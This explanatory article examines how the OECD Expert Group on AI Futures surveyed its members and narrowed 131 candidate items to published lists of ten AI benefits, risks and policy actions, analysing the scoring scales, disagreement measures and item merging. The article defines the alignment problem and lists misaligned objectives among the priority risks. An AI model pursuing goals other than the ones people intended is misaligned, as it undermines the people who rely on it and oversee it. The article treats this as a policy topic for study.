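# How the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures ranked future AI risks, benefits and policy actions for its 2024 paper

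## The Expert Group and its list of candidate risks, benefits and policy actions

On 14 November 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international organisation with 38 member countries, published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* as No. 27 in its series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. This policy paper on the future effects of artificial intelligence (AI) lists ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten priority policy actions for governments. The benefits include faster scientific progress and better forecasting. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and manipulation and disinformation that harm democracy. The policy actions include clearer liability rules and AI "red lines", which the OECD's blog summary of the paper, *AI's potential futures*,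 defines as explicit bans on uses that severely infringe human rights or lend themselves to misuse.

No data exist on how future AI systems will affect economies and societies, so the OECD supplemented its review of research with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. In its simplest form, an organiser draws up a list of items, asks every specialist to judge all of them, and combines the answers. The result depends as much on the list as on who answers, because specialists cannot rank a risk that the organiser left out.

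The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is an advisory group of outside specialists and officials. At its sixth meeting, held the day the paper came out, a co-chair told members that in their first year they had identified, analysed and prioritised over 100 possible benefits, risks and policy actions (OECD, 2025). The thirty published priorities came from this larger set.

### The OECD bodies behind the paper

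A Council leads decision-making at the OECD and oversees committees, each with working parties on narrower subjects. In the one for AI, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), government delegates examine AI policy and help countries apply the OECD's AI Principles. The Secretariat, the OECD's staff, does the day-to-day work. According to the OECD's (2023) concept note for the Expert Group, two parts of the Secretariat set up and ran the group together: the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which takes direction from AIGO, and the Strategic Foresight Unit, which belongs to the office of the Secretary-General.

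The OECD formed a network of outside specialists in 2020 to advise AIGO and the Observatory informally. The Expert Group is one of several groups in that network, so its role was advisory. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's fifth meeting, a co-chair asked members in June 2024 for comments on the draft paper. Secretariat staff would incorporate the comments, and AIGO's government delegates would then review the text before publication. Neither the staff nor the delegates belonged to the Expert Group.

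### Who sat on the Expert Group

The group's three co-chairs came from a university, a company and a government. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Francesca Rossi is an IBM Fellow and the company's global leader for AI ethics. Michael Schönstein headed strategic foresight at the German labour ministry when the group began and later moved to the Federal Chancellery.

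When the group first met, on 13 July 2023, it had 54 experts from at least 21 countries. About one third were women, and the OECD (2023) promised in its summary of the meeting to raise that share over time. By June 2024 the OECD counted more than 65 members. At least some members joined by invitation. The World Privacy Forum announced in *OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Futures*, a notice of the first meeting, that its executive director, Pam Dixon, had been invited.

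The attendance list for July 2023 gives a fair idea of the mix. From companies came Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jade Leung of OpenAI, Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind, Laurens van der Maaten of Meta and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Academic researchers included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec, Asu Ozdaglar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Officials attended from the European Commission, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom. Civil society was a broad category. It took in Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry's power, but also Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. (The list happens to have 54 names as well, but four belong to OECD staff,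 and some members who missed the meeting sent their views in writing.)

At the group's first meeting, members disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models openly. They also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and about how much attention it deserves compared with the more immediate effects of narrower systems. The OECD reports that they agreed the group should record such differences and not force a consensus.

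The meetings left little time to settle any of this in conversation. The OECD planned to hold them every six to eight weeks, mostly online, for 90 minutes each. They would follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. If all 54 members spoke, each would have less than two minutes, even without any presentations from the Secretariat. At the June 2024 meeting, several members complained that a group of 65 made it hard for everyone to contribute thoroughly. A questionnaire avoids this problem because everyone can answer every question, and members had already been told in the concept note to expect some.

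### The plan of work

At the July 2023 meeting the Secretariat presented a sequence of work that it had developed with feedback from AIGO:

1. Stocktaking: collect potential future risks, benefits and policy actions.
2. Prioritisation: choose which of them the group would focus on in the coming year.
3. Research and scenarios: summarise what researchers know about the top issues and describe desirable and undesirable futures.
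4. Governance: examine how well governments and others already manage the most serious risks, and find the gaps.
5. Recommendations: write down priorities for governments to review.

After that the group would decide what to do next. The stated purpose of the second step was to set the Expert Group's own agenda. The OECD similarly told members that the questionnaire would help prioritise the group's future efforts and inform OECD research, including a stocktaking report that the Secretariat was already preparing. Advice to governments was to come last, after scenarios and a review of existing policy. A ranking used to advise governments on priorities has to meet a higher standard than one used to pick topics for a year of discussion, which can be fairly rough because the discussion will correct it. The Secretariat settled the list of items when the main purpose was still to set the group's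 agenda.

### Where the candidate items came from

The Secretariat needed a list of candidate items for members to rate, each a single possible benefit, risk or policy action. In its summary of the group's second meeting, the OECD (2024) writes that the list came from extensive research by the OECD, discussions at earlier events and roundtables, and feedback from Expert Group members. It does not name the earlier events or say which items came from which source. The OECD's web page for the workstream, *AI Futures*, lists five events held before the group first met, beginning with a January 2022 roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI by 2032. The OECD's summaries of some of these events are detailed enough to show what ideas the Secretariat already had when it began drafting.

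On 20 October 2022 the Secretariat held a closed discussion with 11 outside specialists, as part of an OECD project on existential risks, meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity. Four of the 11 worked at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Most of the others came from institutes or funders concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. As the OECD (2023) records, they named these risks:

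- the use of AI in weapons, above all cyber weapons;
- mass persuasion and manipulation;
- the loss of jobs, with programmers and other well-paid workers perhaps more exposed than low-paid ones;
- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure such as chemical or nuclear plants;
- governments and companies using AI to profile, manipulate or censor people;
- too much trust in flawed systems;
- a decline in the quality of online text as AI output fills the internet and then becomes training data for the next systems.

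They also wanted governments to measure AI progress, track incidents and deal with the concentration of power in a few companies. But they conceded that very little was understood about how significant the risks of AI were.

Several of these worries, including cyberattacks, manipulation, failures in critical systems and concentrated power, reappear two years later among the ten priority risks. The event may not be their source, because these were common concerns by 2022 and the Secretariat could have found any of them in the literature it was reviewing. A clearer link is that seven of the 11 outside participants also attended the Expert Group's first meeting. In a caution attached to the summary, the OECD called the event an initial scoping by experts focused on long-term risks and promised to seek broader input.

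Some of that broader input came from a public OECD conference on AI and work in March 2023, where five panellists discussed the main risks of the next ten years. The OECD's *AI Foresight* (2023) lists the threats they had in common. Some overlapped with the October discussion, but the panel put more weight on social and economic matters: opaque systems, public misconceptions of what AI can do, and widening inequality. Schönstein, a panellist, argued that AI may bring higher returns to workers who are already highly skilled. The panellists also named a race among companies and governments to develop AI, the alignment problem (AI systems acting in ways that do not match the goals people intended) and failures that cascade through interconnected systems. Dixon and Lundblad, who both later joined the Expert Group, objected to the prominence of expert teams centred on the "Global North".

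The last of the five events before the group's first meeting was an online roundtable on 31 May 2023, which dealt mainly with policy. The OECD held it because the G7 group of leading industrial democracies had asked the OECD and other organisations to look into generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The three co-chairs each introduced a topic, and 14 other experts took part, most of whom the OECD was considering for the Expert Group. Eight of the 14 attended the group's first meeting six weeks later. According to the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), the three questions for discussion were how governments might control the release of powerful models, how they could experiment with regulation, and how to measure AI's abilities against those of humans.

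In their answers, participants proposed that regulators, researchers and auditors should be able to test a model before its release. They suggested evidence standards like those in healthcare, which would require a developer to show that a product works and that its potential harms have been reduced. Another idea was to regulate the applications that companies build on top of a model, so that requirements on data and quality would pass back to the model's developer. Participants also called for labels on AI-generated content, mandatory risk evaluations, and a penalty known as algorithmic disgorgement, which forces a company to delete models that it developed with flawed data. One participant doubted that labels could work in areas such as customer service, where a human agent may rely on AI for anything from a small part of a reply to all of it. One contributor warned in writing against large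 regulatory regimes that cover every sector at once, saying they would stifle innovation.

None of these three events was mainly about benefits, so the candidate benefits must have come mostly from the OECD's own research, other events or the members. This makes their origins harder to trace than those of the risks.

The meeting of 13 July 2023 dealt mainly with introductions and the group's purpose, and it contributed few specific items to the list. The Secretariat also used it to explain the idea of the questionnaire. Members praised the plan to look at good futures as well as bad ones. They asked for a substantial focus on the social and psychological changes caused by AI, which they thought the literature often overlooks, and they wanted the group to start from existing work. Someone also suggested a taxonomy of risks and benefits.

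After the meeting, the Secretariat sent members its draft survey items and they commented in writing, in their own time, in what the OECD calls an asynchronous brainstorming and validation exercise. This was the specialists' chance to change the list before rating it. The survey opened in August 2023, so the items were final within seven weeks of the first meeting. The OECD does not report how many members replied or what they added, removed or reworded, so it is hard to tell whether the exercise reshaped the list or mostly confirmed it. When members discussed the survey in September, they generally approved of the range of options, though some thought it too long. Their approval is some evidence in the list's favour, but it is limited because they had already had the chance to amend it.

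The outcome was 131 candidate items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy actions, which the OECD at this stage called "solutions". Members would score each item from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for actionability. The list had twice as many risks as benefits, and the proportions were only slightly different in a later tally of 125 items. The published paper lists ten priorities of each kind, so a candidate benefit had almost a one in two chance of becoming a priority, compared with about one in four for a risk and one in seven for a policy action.

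## What the survey measured: importance, actionability and disagreement

A completed survey contained two ratings for each of the 131 candidate items, or 262 in total. The Secretariat presented early results at the group's second meeting, a few weeks after the survey opened. The group met in two sessions, on 18 and 20 September 2023, to suit different time zones. The OECD's summary of the meeting reproduces the survey instructions that members received.

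### The two questions

For importance, members judged how important it is that governments focus on an item. They had to weigh the size of its potential impact and the probability of that impact. The impact of a risk might be the level of harm, that of a benefit the good it does to society or the economy, and that of a policy action the positive change it would bring. The Secretariat described six points on the scale:

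| Rating | Meaning for governments and the international community |
|---|---|
| 0 | In no way important |
| 2 | Of marginal importance |
| 4 | Somewhat important |
| 6 | Important, but not among the most important issues |
| 8 | Among the most important issues |
| 10 | The most important issue |

For actionability, members judged how far a group of like-minded countries could make a significant difference, assuming that political will exists. They could consider anything relevant, including feasibility, complexity, financial resources and technical ability now and in the future. The Secretariat suggested that they think about the next 10 to 20 years, a horizon it gave only for this question. It described three ratings:

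- 0: governments have no meaningful way to reduce the risk, help bring about the benefit or implement the policy action effectively, even if they act together.
- 5: like-minded governments could have some influence, but their success may be partial or uncertain, or may require unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration.
- 10: like-minded governments, acting on their own, would be nearly certain to remove almost all of the risk, realise the benefit or implement the policy action effectively.

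Members had to assume political will, so a high actionability score does not mean that governments are likely to adopt a policy. That assumption makes sense for an advisory group that hopes to create political will, but it sets aside political obstacles, which can make a large difference. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European AI specialists to rate possible developments in AI policy separately for probability and desirability. The specialists tended to see desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, as less probable and less feasible.

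Members could also follow the instructions correctly and give a rating of 5 for quite different reasons. One might think governments could be sure of removing half of a risk, another that they had an even chance of removing all of it, and a third that they would succeed completely but at enormous cost.

At the September meeting, some members suggested rating sustainable funding separately, because funding was only one of many factors in actionability. They also pointed out that the definition of actionability did not explicitly mention adoption by cities, businesses and communities. The OECD records no reply from the Secretariat to either point.

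### The four quadrants

The Secretariat plotted the items on a graph with importance on one axis and actionability on the other, and divided it into four quadrants. It later renamed at least three of them:

| Importance | Actionability | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
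| Low | High | Nice to haves | No new name recorded |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability means they expect action to be difficult, not that it is a low priority. The Secretariat agreed to explain this in its reports on the survey. A grave risk that governments do not yet know how to reduce may need more research and money than one they can already handle.

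The OECD does not explain in its summary where it drew the lines between high and low. It could have used the midpoint of each scale, 5, or the median, which would put half of the items on each side. The choice makes a big difference if the ratings were close together, as they may well have been, since the Secretariat had already picked the items for their potential significance. If nearly every item averaged between 5 and 8 for importance, a line at 5 would leave the two low-importance quadrants almost empty, while a line at the median would put half of the items there, some of them labelled "not worth it".

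### Disagreement, and what a mean hides

The Secretariat also calculated a measure of variance for each item to show how much members disagreed, and suggested that the items with the highest variance might be good topics for debate. The OECD does not give the formula in its summary. An ordinary variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. It is zero if everyone gives the same rating, and on a scale from 0 to 10 it can reach 25, when half the members answer 0 and half answer 10.

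The following ratings are invented. Ten members rate the importance of two items:

| Invented item | Importance ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 0.4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7 | 9 |

For item A, four ratings are one point from the mean and the others equal it. The squared differences add up to 4, and dividing by the ten ratings gives a variance of 0.4. For item B, every rating is three points from the mean, so every squared difference is 9 and the variance is also 9.

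Suppose that all ten members also give both items 6 for actionability, and that the lines between the quadrants are at 5. Both items then fall at the same point on the graph, among the "policy opportunities". That point is a fair description of what everyone thinks of item A, but it doesn't match anyone's opinion of item B. Five members consider item B the most important issue of all. The other five consider it only somewhat important, and their ratings alone would make it a "nice to have".

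The mean of item B also depends more on who answers. It would fall to 6.7 without one of the members who gave it 10, and rise to 7.3 without one of those who gave it 4. Leaving out any one member would change the mean of item A by about 0.1 at most.

Variance distinguishes item A from item B, but it doesn't show how the ratings cluster. A hypothetical item C with two ratings of 1, four of 8 and four of 9 would also have a mean of 7, and its variance of 9.2 would be almost the same as item B's. Yet eight members would broadly agree about item C and two would dissent strongly, while item B splits the group in half. Ojanen and colleagues used a measure that would separate these cases, the share of answers at the same end of the scale. They called consensus high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. If ratings above 5 count as one end of the OECD's scale, item A has high consensus, item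 C has medium consensus with exactly 80%, and item B has none.

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to show all the ratings. The OECD reports that one expert suggested this at the Expert Group's November 2024 meeting, proposing to present the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus.

Even a full distribution of ratings does not show why members disagree. Some may have different beliefs about AI, while others may understand the question differently. On the importance scale, 10 is defined as the most important issue for governments, with no mention of AI, so members can interpret it in different ways. A member who compares an item with war and climate change will give it a lower rating than one who compares it with the other 130 items, even if they agree about everything else.

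In September, members suggested discussing the disputed items to find the source of the disagreement, and the Secretariat saw this as a task for later meetings and scenario exercises. Members also proposed the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversial topic until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The Secretariat noted the idea and said members would receive drafts of future publications to check whether the OECD had described the debates fairly.

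### Probability and magnitude in one number

Members had to combine the probability and size of an impact in their heads, and they reported only the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one harm has an 80% chance of happening and would cost $10 billion, while another has a 0.8% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, is $8 billion in both cases, so a member who rates harms by expected loss should give both the same rating.

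Governments would still have to treat the two risks differently. They can collect data on the likely harm, adjust their rules and compensate the victims, but they would have to prepare for the catastrophe without any experience of it. The catastrophe's rating also depends much more on a guess about its probability. If that probability is one percentage point higher than estimated, the expected loss rises from $8 billion to $18 billion. For the likely harm, the same error adds only $0.1 billion.

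The Secretariat did not tell members to multiply the two factors or give them any other way to weigh them. A cautious member could therefore rate the catastrophe far above the likely harm. Members' ratings could differ even if their beliefs were identical, or match even if their beliefs were very different.

Researchers can measure the probability and magnitude of harm separately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. For each risk, specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths). A specialist who expected minor harm but saw a small chance of disaster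 could put most of the points on the second level and a few on the fifth.

Their results show the problem with means in real data. In a scenario without additional measures against AI risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competition among developers and states both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information had a mean of 3.44. But the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 16.6% for competition and 12.8% for false information. The margins of error overlap, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the three risks would look almost identical from mean severity alone.

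By June 2024, the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit was preparing a separate, experimental forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind to estimate the likelihood of some of the benefits and risks the Expert Group had identified. The OECD planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people who have a good record of prediction but don't necessarily know much about AI.

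### Government focus is different from danger

Members were judging whether governments should focus on an item, so the importance ratings reflect more than how dangerous a risk is. A serious risk that companies have strong reasons to fix themselves may need less government attention than a smaller one that nobody else will deal with. Some members may also have rated risks lower in importance if governments can do little about them, although the actionability question was meant to capture this.

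Small changes in a question can change how risks rank. When Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to choose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth when specialists rated severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, because specialists could choose their top concerns from all the risks but rated severity only in their own areas of expertise.

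The OECD's approach has an advantage for advising governments because its second question covers how easy each risk would be to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask this, and they acknowledge that their priorities therefore rest on perceived danger. A minister with a limited budget might prefer to start with a moderate risk that is easy to fix. Keeping the second question separate from importance also lets readers see whether a risk scored low because members thought it minor or because they thought it intractable.

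### One scale for benefits, risks and policy actions

The importance and actionability questions have different meanings for different kinds of item. Actionability measures whether governments could reduce the harm from a risk, but for a policy action it is mainly about whether they could implement it. Governments might be nearly certain that they could introduce a new liability law, which would justify an actionability rating close to 10, without knowing whether the law would prevent any harm. Its likely effects belong under importance, where members had to consider the positive change that a policy action could bring and how probable that change was. Ratings for risks are therefore not comparable with ratings for policy actions.

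A member who expects AI to raise productivity enormously may still see little need for governments to focus on it, if they think companies will achieve this without much help. This could partly explain why members rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits in the early results. Some members attributed the difference to familiarity.

These problems are less serious when risks are ranked only against other risks, as in the published paper's three separate lists. But even risks are hard to place on one scale. Saeri and colleagues described each level of severity in detail for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms, yet they acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas. For example, they placed permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as one million deaths, but it might be closer to 100 million. Members of the Expert Group had only the short, general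 descriptions in the table above.

### The length of the survey and the number of answers

At 15 seconds per rating, the 262 ratings would take more than an hour. The members who found the survey too long suggested that the OECD might have to shorten it for a wider audience. The OECD records no reply. People who tire during a long questionnaire may stop distinguishing carefully between items. But ranking 131 items would have been much harder for members, and ratings allow ties. Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions after their first round because respondents found some of them difficult and considered many of the options equal.

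The OECD's summary of the September meeting does not give the number of respondents or the scores of individual items. The OECD explains that it left out the results because they were preliminary and changed when more answers arrived after the meeting. It promised to publish the final results in two later reports. The group had 54 members in July 2023, so the number of respondents is unlikely to have been much higher. The September attendance list has 32 names apart from OECD staff, but the members who attended were not necessarily the ones who answered.

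A few dozen answers would be normal for this kind of survey. Ojanen and colleagues had 22 respondents in their first round and 19 in their second, and Saeri and colleagues had between 34 and 163 for each risk. The exact number still matters for items with similar scores. One person changing a rating from 4 to 10 would raise the mean by 0.1 if 54 members answered, but by 0.3 if only 20 did. An increase of 0.3 could easily move an item past several others on a list of 43 risks or 67 policy actions.

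## From survey scores to three lists of ten

The Secretariat began using the scores before all the answers had arrived. At the September 2023 meeting, Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit presented desirable and undesirable futures based on the early results. The Secretariat planned to turn them into scenarios for the group's next meeting, on 9 November, where members would work out which policies would lead towards the good futures and away from the bad ones.

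### The scenario filter and the paired futures

The Secretariat used only items that ranked in the top 20% for importance and the upper half for actionability. One fifth of the 131 items is about 26, so the futures drew on at most that many. The OECD does not name the items used or report how many important ones were excluded for low actionability.

Its table of futures has six entries on each side, and five of them form clear pairs:

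| Desirable future | Undesirable future |
|---|---|
| Controlled training and deployment of high-risk models | No governance of high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | No such tools |
| International cooperation on safe and ethical AI | A race to the bottom between countries, which blocks shared rules |
| Widely shared benefits | Benefits for a select few |
| Controls on excessive concentrations of power | Harmful concentration of power through AI |

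The remaining two futures have no direct opposite in the table. The desirable one is an empowered public with strong democratic oversight, and the undesirable one is frequent misuse of AI by malicious actors.

The actionability condition makes sense for a policy exercise, since members would have little to discuss if governments could do nothing. But it also excludes grave risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce, and a workshop might have been a good place to look for ideas.

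The table barely covers benefits. One pair deals with how widely people share them, but no entry mentions science, healthcare or productivity. The filter may explain this. The survey had only 21 benefits, and members rated them somewhat less important than risks, so few would have reached the top fifth if the Secretariat applied a single cutoff to the whole list.

The first pair has a different problem, which is that the Secretariat wrote a policy into one of the good futures. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook*, lists that policy, the controlled training and deployment of high-risk AI, among the policy actions in the survey. The exercise was supposed to find out which policies lead to the good futures, but members who accepted this future as desirable had already accepted the policy.

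In September, members were pleased that the early results showed them converging on controlling dangerous models while limiting concentrations of power. They also seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm, while more controlled release might help. They asked the Secretariat to add context to the scenarios, because countries differ in industrial development and regulatory culture. One expert pointed out that the same scenario would unfold differently from country to country, and suggested that a scenario about a risk that has already become real should cover how the risk develops from there.

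### The November 2023 exercise and its later use

The group held its third meeting on 9 November 2023 in hybrid form, alongside meetings of the OECD's expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. In June 2024, co-chair Francesca Rossi described exercises about possible futures as a way to find paths to positive ones and actions that would steer away from negative ones. In its summary of the November meeting, the OECD does not mention any policy action that the exercises added, removed or moved up. The undesirable futures do resemble several of the published risks, including competitive races, concentrated power and inequality. This is weak evidence that the exercises shaped the lists, because the futures and the risks came from the same survey.

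Some members wanted more scenario work in the group's second year. One of them proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. For example, language models might improve a great deal but still make things up. The effects of one change are easier to trace in such a scenario than in one where everything is different.

The scenarios also reached governments separately from the lists. On 15 and 16 October 2024, the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a forum that helps shape the organisation's direction, discussed the future of global AI governance. The OECD structured the meeting around foresight scenarios based on its own analysis and on consultations with scientists, industry, emerging and developing economies, and other international organisations. Non-member countries and business and trade union representatives joined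 the first part. Only member countries took part in the second, which dealt with the OECD's own role.

A month later, Michael Schönstein told the Expert Group that its scenarios had been a key input to that meeting. The OECD links his remark to the summary of the November 2023 exercise. So before the OECD published its thirty priorities, governments were discussing scenarios that grew out of the actionability filter.

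### The draft of June 2024

By June 2024, Rossi counted 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy actions, or 125 items in all. The survey had five more risks and one more policy action. The OECD does not explain the difference in its summary of the meeting. The Secretariat could have merged overlapping items or dropped some, but only after the survey opened, because members had all 131 items to rate.

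Rossi said that the draft report prioritised the ten "most important" items of each kind, but she did not mention actionability. If the Secretariat chose the items by importance alone, the lists and the scenarios rest on different criteria. A risk with a mean of 9 for importance and 3 for actionability could not have entered the scenarios, but it would be a strong candidate for the list of ten. The difference matters most for policy actions, because a government may want to hear about a grave risk that it can barely influence but has less use for a policy that it cannot carry out. Rossi may, however, have used "most important" loosely to mean "top", in which case actionability could have played some part.

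In 2023 the OECD promised two reports, the first on milestones, risks and benefits, and the second on policy actions and approaches to governance. The paper of November 2024 combines the two subjects, but its title and abstract do not mention milestones. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) had promised insights into key milestones in the development of advanced AI, and had listed them first.

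The OECD also changed its name for the policy actions. Members rated them in the 2023 survey under the name "solutions". The OECD then called them "policy options" in June 2024 and "policy imperatives" in the published title, which sounds much more urgent.

### The published priorities

In its blog summary, the OECD lists the priorities in this order (the wording here is shorter):

| | Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
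|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| 4 | Progress on global challenges such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
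| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Measures against competitive races |
| 6 | Better information | Disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of workers for disruption |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| 9 | Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque, unaccountable systems | Measures against excessive concentration of power |
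| 10 | Transparent, accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies for specific benefits |

The thirty priorities cover fewer than thirty subjects. Inequality appears under both benefits and risks, because AI could reduce or increase it. Competitive races and concentrated power each appear as a risk and as something for governments to prevent. These two policy actions are goals that could each involve many measures. For concentration of power, the OECD mentions fair competition, stronger regulators, digital public goods and international cooperation.

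### An unequal cut

Measured against the June count, the ten places on each list amount to very different shares:

| Kind of item | In the 2023 survey | In June 2024 | Published | Share of June total | Places at an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 21 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 5 |
| Risks | 43 | 38 | 10 | 26% | 9 |
| Policy actions | 67 | 66 | 10 | 15% | 16 |

The last column shows how many risks, benefits and policy actions would have been among the thirty priorities if the OECD had selected 24% of each. Instead of ten of each, there would have been five benefits and sixteen policy actions.

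If the lists follow the scores, the tenth benefit ranked just above the middle of its group, while the eleventh policy action missed the list despite scoring higher than 55 others. "Priority" therefore means something different in each list. Lists of equal length still make sense because they are easy to remember and keep a paper about AI's future from focusing mostly on its dangers.

The shares are also accurate only if each published priority corresponds to one candidate item. If some priorities combine several candidates, as their broad wording suggests, the real shares would be higher.

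### How merging can change a ranking

Suppose that members have rated five risks and only three can become priorities. The scores are invented:

| Invented risk | Mean importance |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 8.2 |
| Political disinformation | 7.9 |
| Job losses | 7.7 |
| Loss of privacy | 7.6 |
| Deepfake fraud | 7.1 |

The first three make the list. An editor then merges political disinformation and deepfake fraud because both depend on convincing fakes. If the merged item receives the average of the two scores, 7.5, it drops to last place and loss of privacy becomes a priority instead. If it keeps the higher score, 7.9, it stays second, and fraud becomes part of a priority although members rated it lowest. If members rate the merged item afresh, they may well give it more than 7.9, because it includes the harm from both.

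Merging two items already on the list also frees a place. If the editor combines cyberattacks and political disinformation into "malicious use", loss of privacy moves up to fill that place, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

Some of the published priorities may have come from such merging. The OECD lists "manipulation, disinformation, fraud and resulting harms to democracy" as a single risk in the paper's abstract, and healthcare and education as a single benefit in the blog summary. The Secretariat may have worded these items broadly from the start or merged them while drafting. The OECD does not explain in its abstract, blog summary or meeting summaries how it scored any merged items.

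### Whether the lists follow the scores

Those documents also don't show whether the ten priorities of each kind are the ten with the highest mean scores, or whether their order is a ranking. The blog summary's numbering may be only for convenience. At least one of the OECD's two orders is not a ranking, because the abstract mentions AI safety before risk management, while the blog lists risk management fourth and safety research sixth.

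The chapter in the *Digital Economy Outlook* allows a partial check, because the OECD lists there the five policy actions that members agreed were most important:

- liability rules for harm caused by AI;
- a requirement that AI systems reveal that they are AI when they interact with people;
- research on how to evaluate AI systems and prevent accidents and misuse;
- red lines, such as bans on certain uses;
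- controlled training and deployment of high-risk systems.

Liability rules and red lines rank first and second among the published policy actions, and the research fits well under AI safety. The other two are harder to find. The published action on disclosure, as the OECD describes it in the blog, would make developers reveal how they built and tested their models, which is a different duty from telling customers they are talking to a machine. Controlled training and deployment has no entry of its own, though risk management may include some of it.

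The chapter also mentions proposals that attracted less agreement, including moratoriums on advanced AI and international declarations about the risks of AGI. None of these became a priority. Among the risks, members ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values as one of the most important, and misaligned objectives are on the published list. So the lists broadly reflect the survey, but the Secretariat seems to have reworded or regrouped some items. Research comes before red lines in the chapter but four places after them in the published list, so the two orders cannot both be rankings of the same items by the same scores.

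### The gap analysis and the review

The draft added to the lists an analysis of existing policy, meant to show where governments had already begun to act and where gaps remained. In the survey, the Secretariat had asked members how much governments could do, but not how much they were already doing. A very important policy action can need little new effort if most countries have adopted it, while a slightly less important one may be almost completely neglected. The OECD does not report whether the gaps influenced the choice of the ten or whether the Secretariat studied them only after choosing.

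Less than five months passed between the June meeting and publication, and in that time members commented and AIGO's delegates carried out their review. The delegates already knew of the work, because the June meeting directly followed one of their own and they were welcome to attend. The OECD does not say in its summaries what the members or the delegates changed.

When a member asked in June for more attention to national security, the Secretariat answered that defence is outside the OECD's remit, so it had few options for recommending policy on the subject. The specialists the OECD consulted in October 2022 had named the use of AI in weapons as a risk, but weapons have no entry among the ten published risks, apart from cyberattacks. Members may have given weapons low scores, or the Secretariat may have left them out of the survey or the final list because of the remit.

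## What the ranking can and cannot show

The survey does not show that most AI specialists agree with its ten priority risks, or that the tenth risk matters more than the eleventh. A minister who reads that experts have identified ten priority risks may conclude both, and there are some reasons to believe each.

### Who the experts were

The Expert Group's founders wrote on the OECD's website that they spent several months building the membership with OECD staff. Because the organisers chose the members rather than drawing them at random from the world's AI specialists, nobody can calculate from the ratings how closely specialists elsewhere would agree.

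A trade press article, PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, describes the paper as drawing on the "collective wisdom" of seventy leading specialists and attributes its recommendations to the Expert Group. The OECD's abstract is more careful, describing the paper as both a digest of research and "informed by" the group's insights.

A random sample would have been hard to draw because there is no register of people who understand AI's future effects. Sampling AI researchers instead would have produced many engineers and few people who know about labour markets or elections. The group's members came from fields including healthcare, education, robotics, defence and philosophy, and their employers ranged from AI companies to some of those companies' critics. An item that scored well with all of them would have convinced people with very different interests. Checking whether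 any item did would require scores for each part of the group, which the OECD's meeting summaries do not include.

The group was less broad geographically. The OECD's attendance list for the first meeting includes nobody from an institution based in Africa, Latin America, China or India. Some members warned at that meeting against a split in which the OECD sets standards and developing countries follow them. This gap matters less for advice to OECD governments than it would for a claim about the world's priorities.

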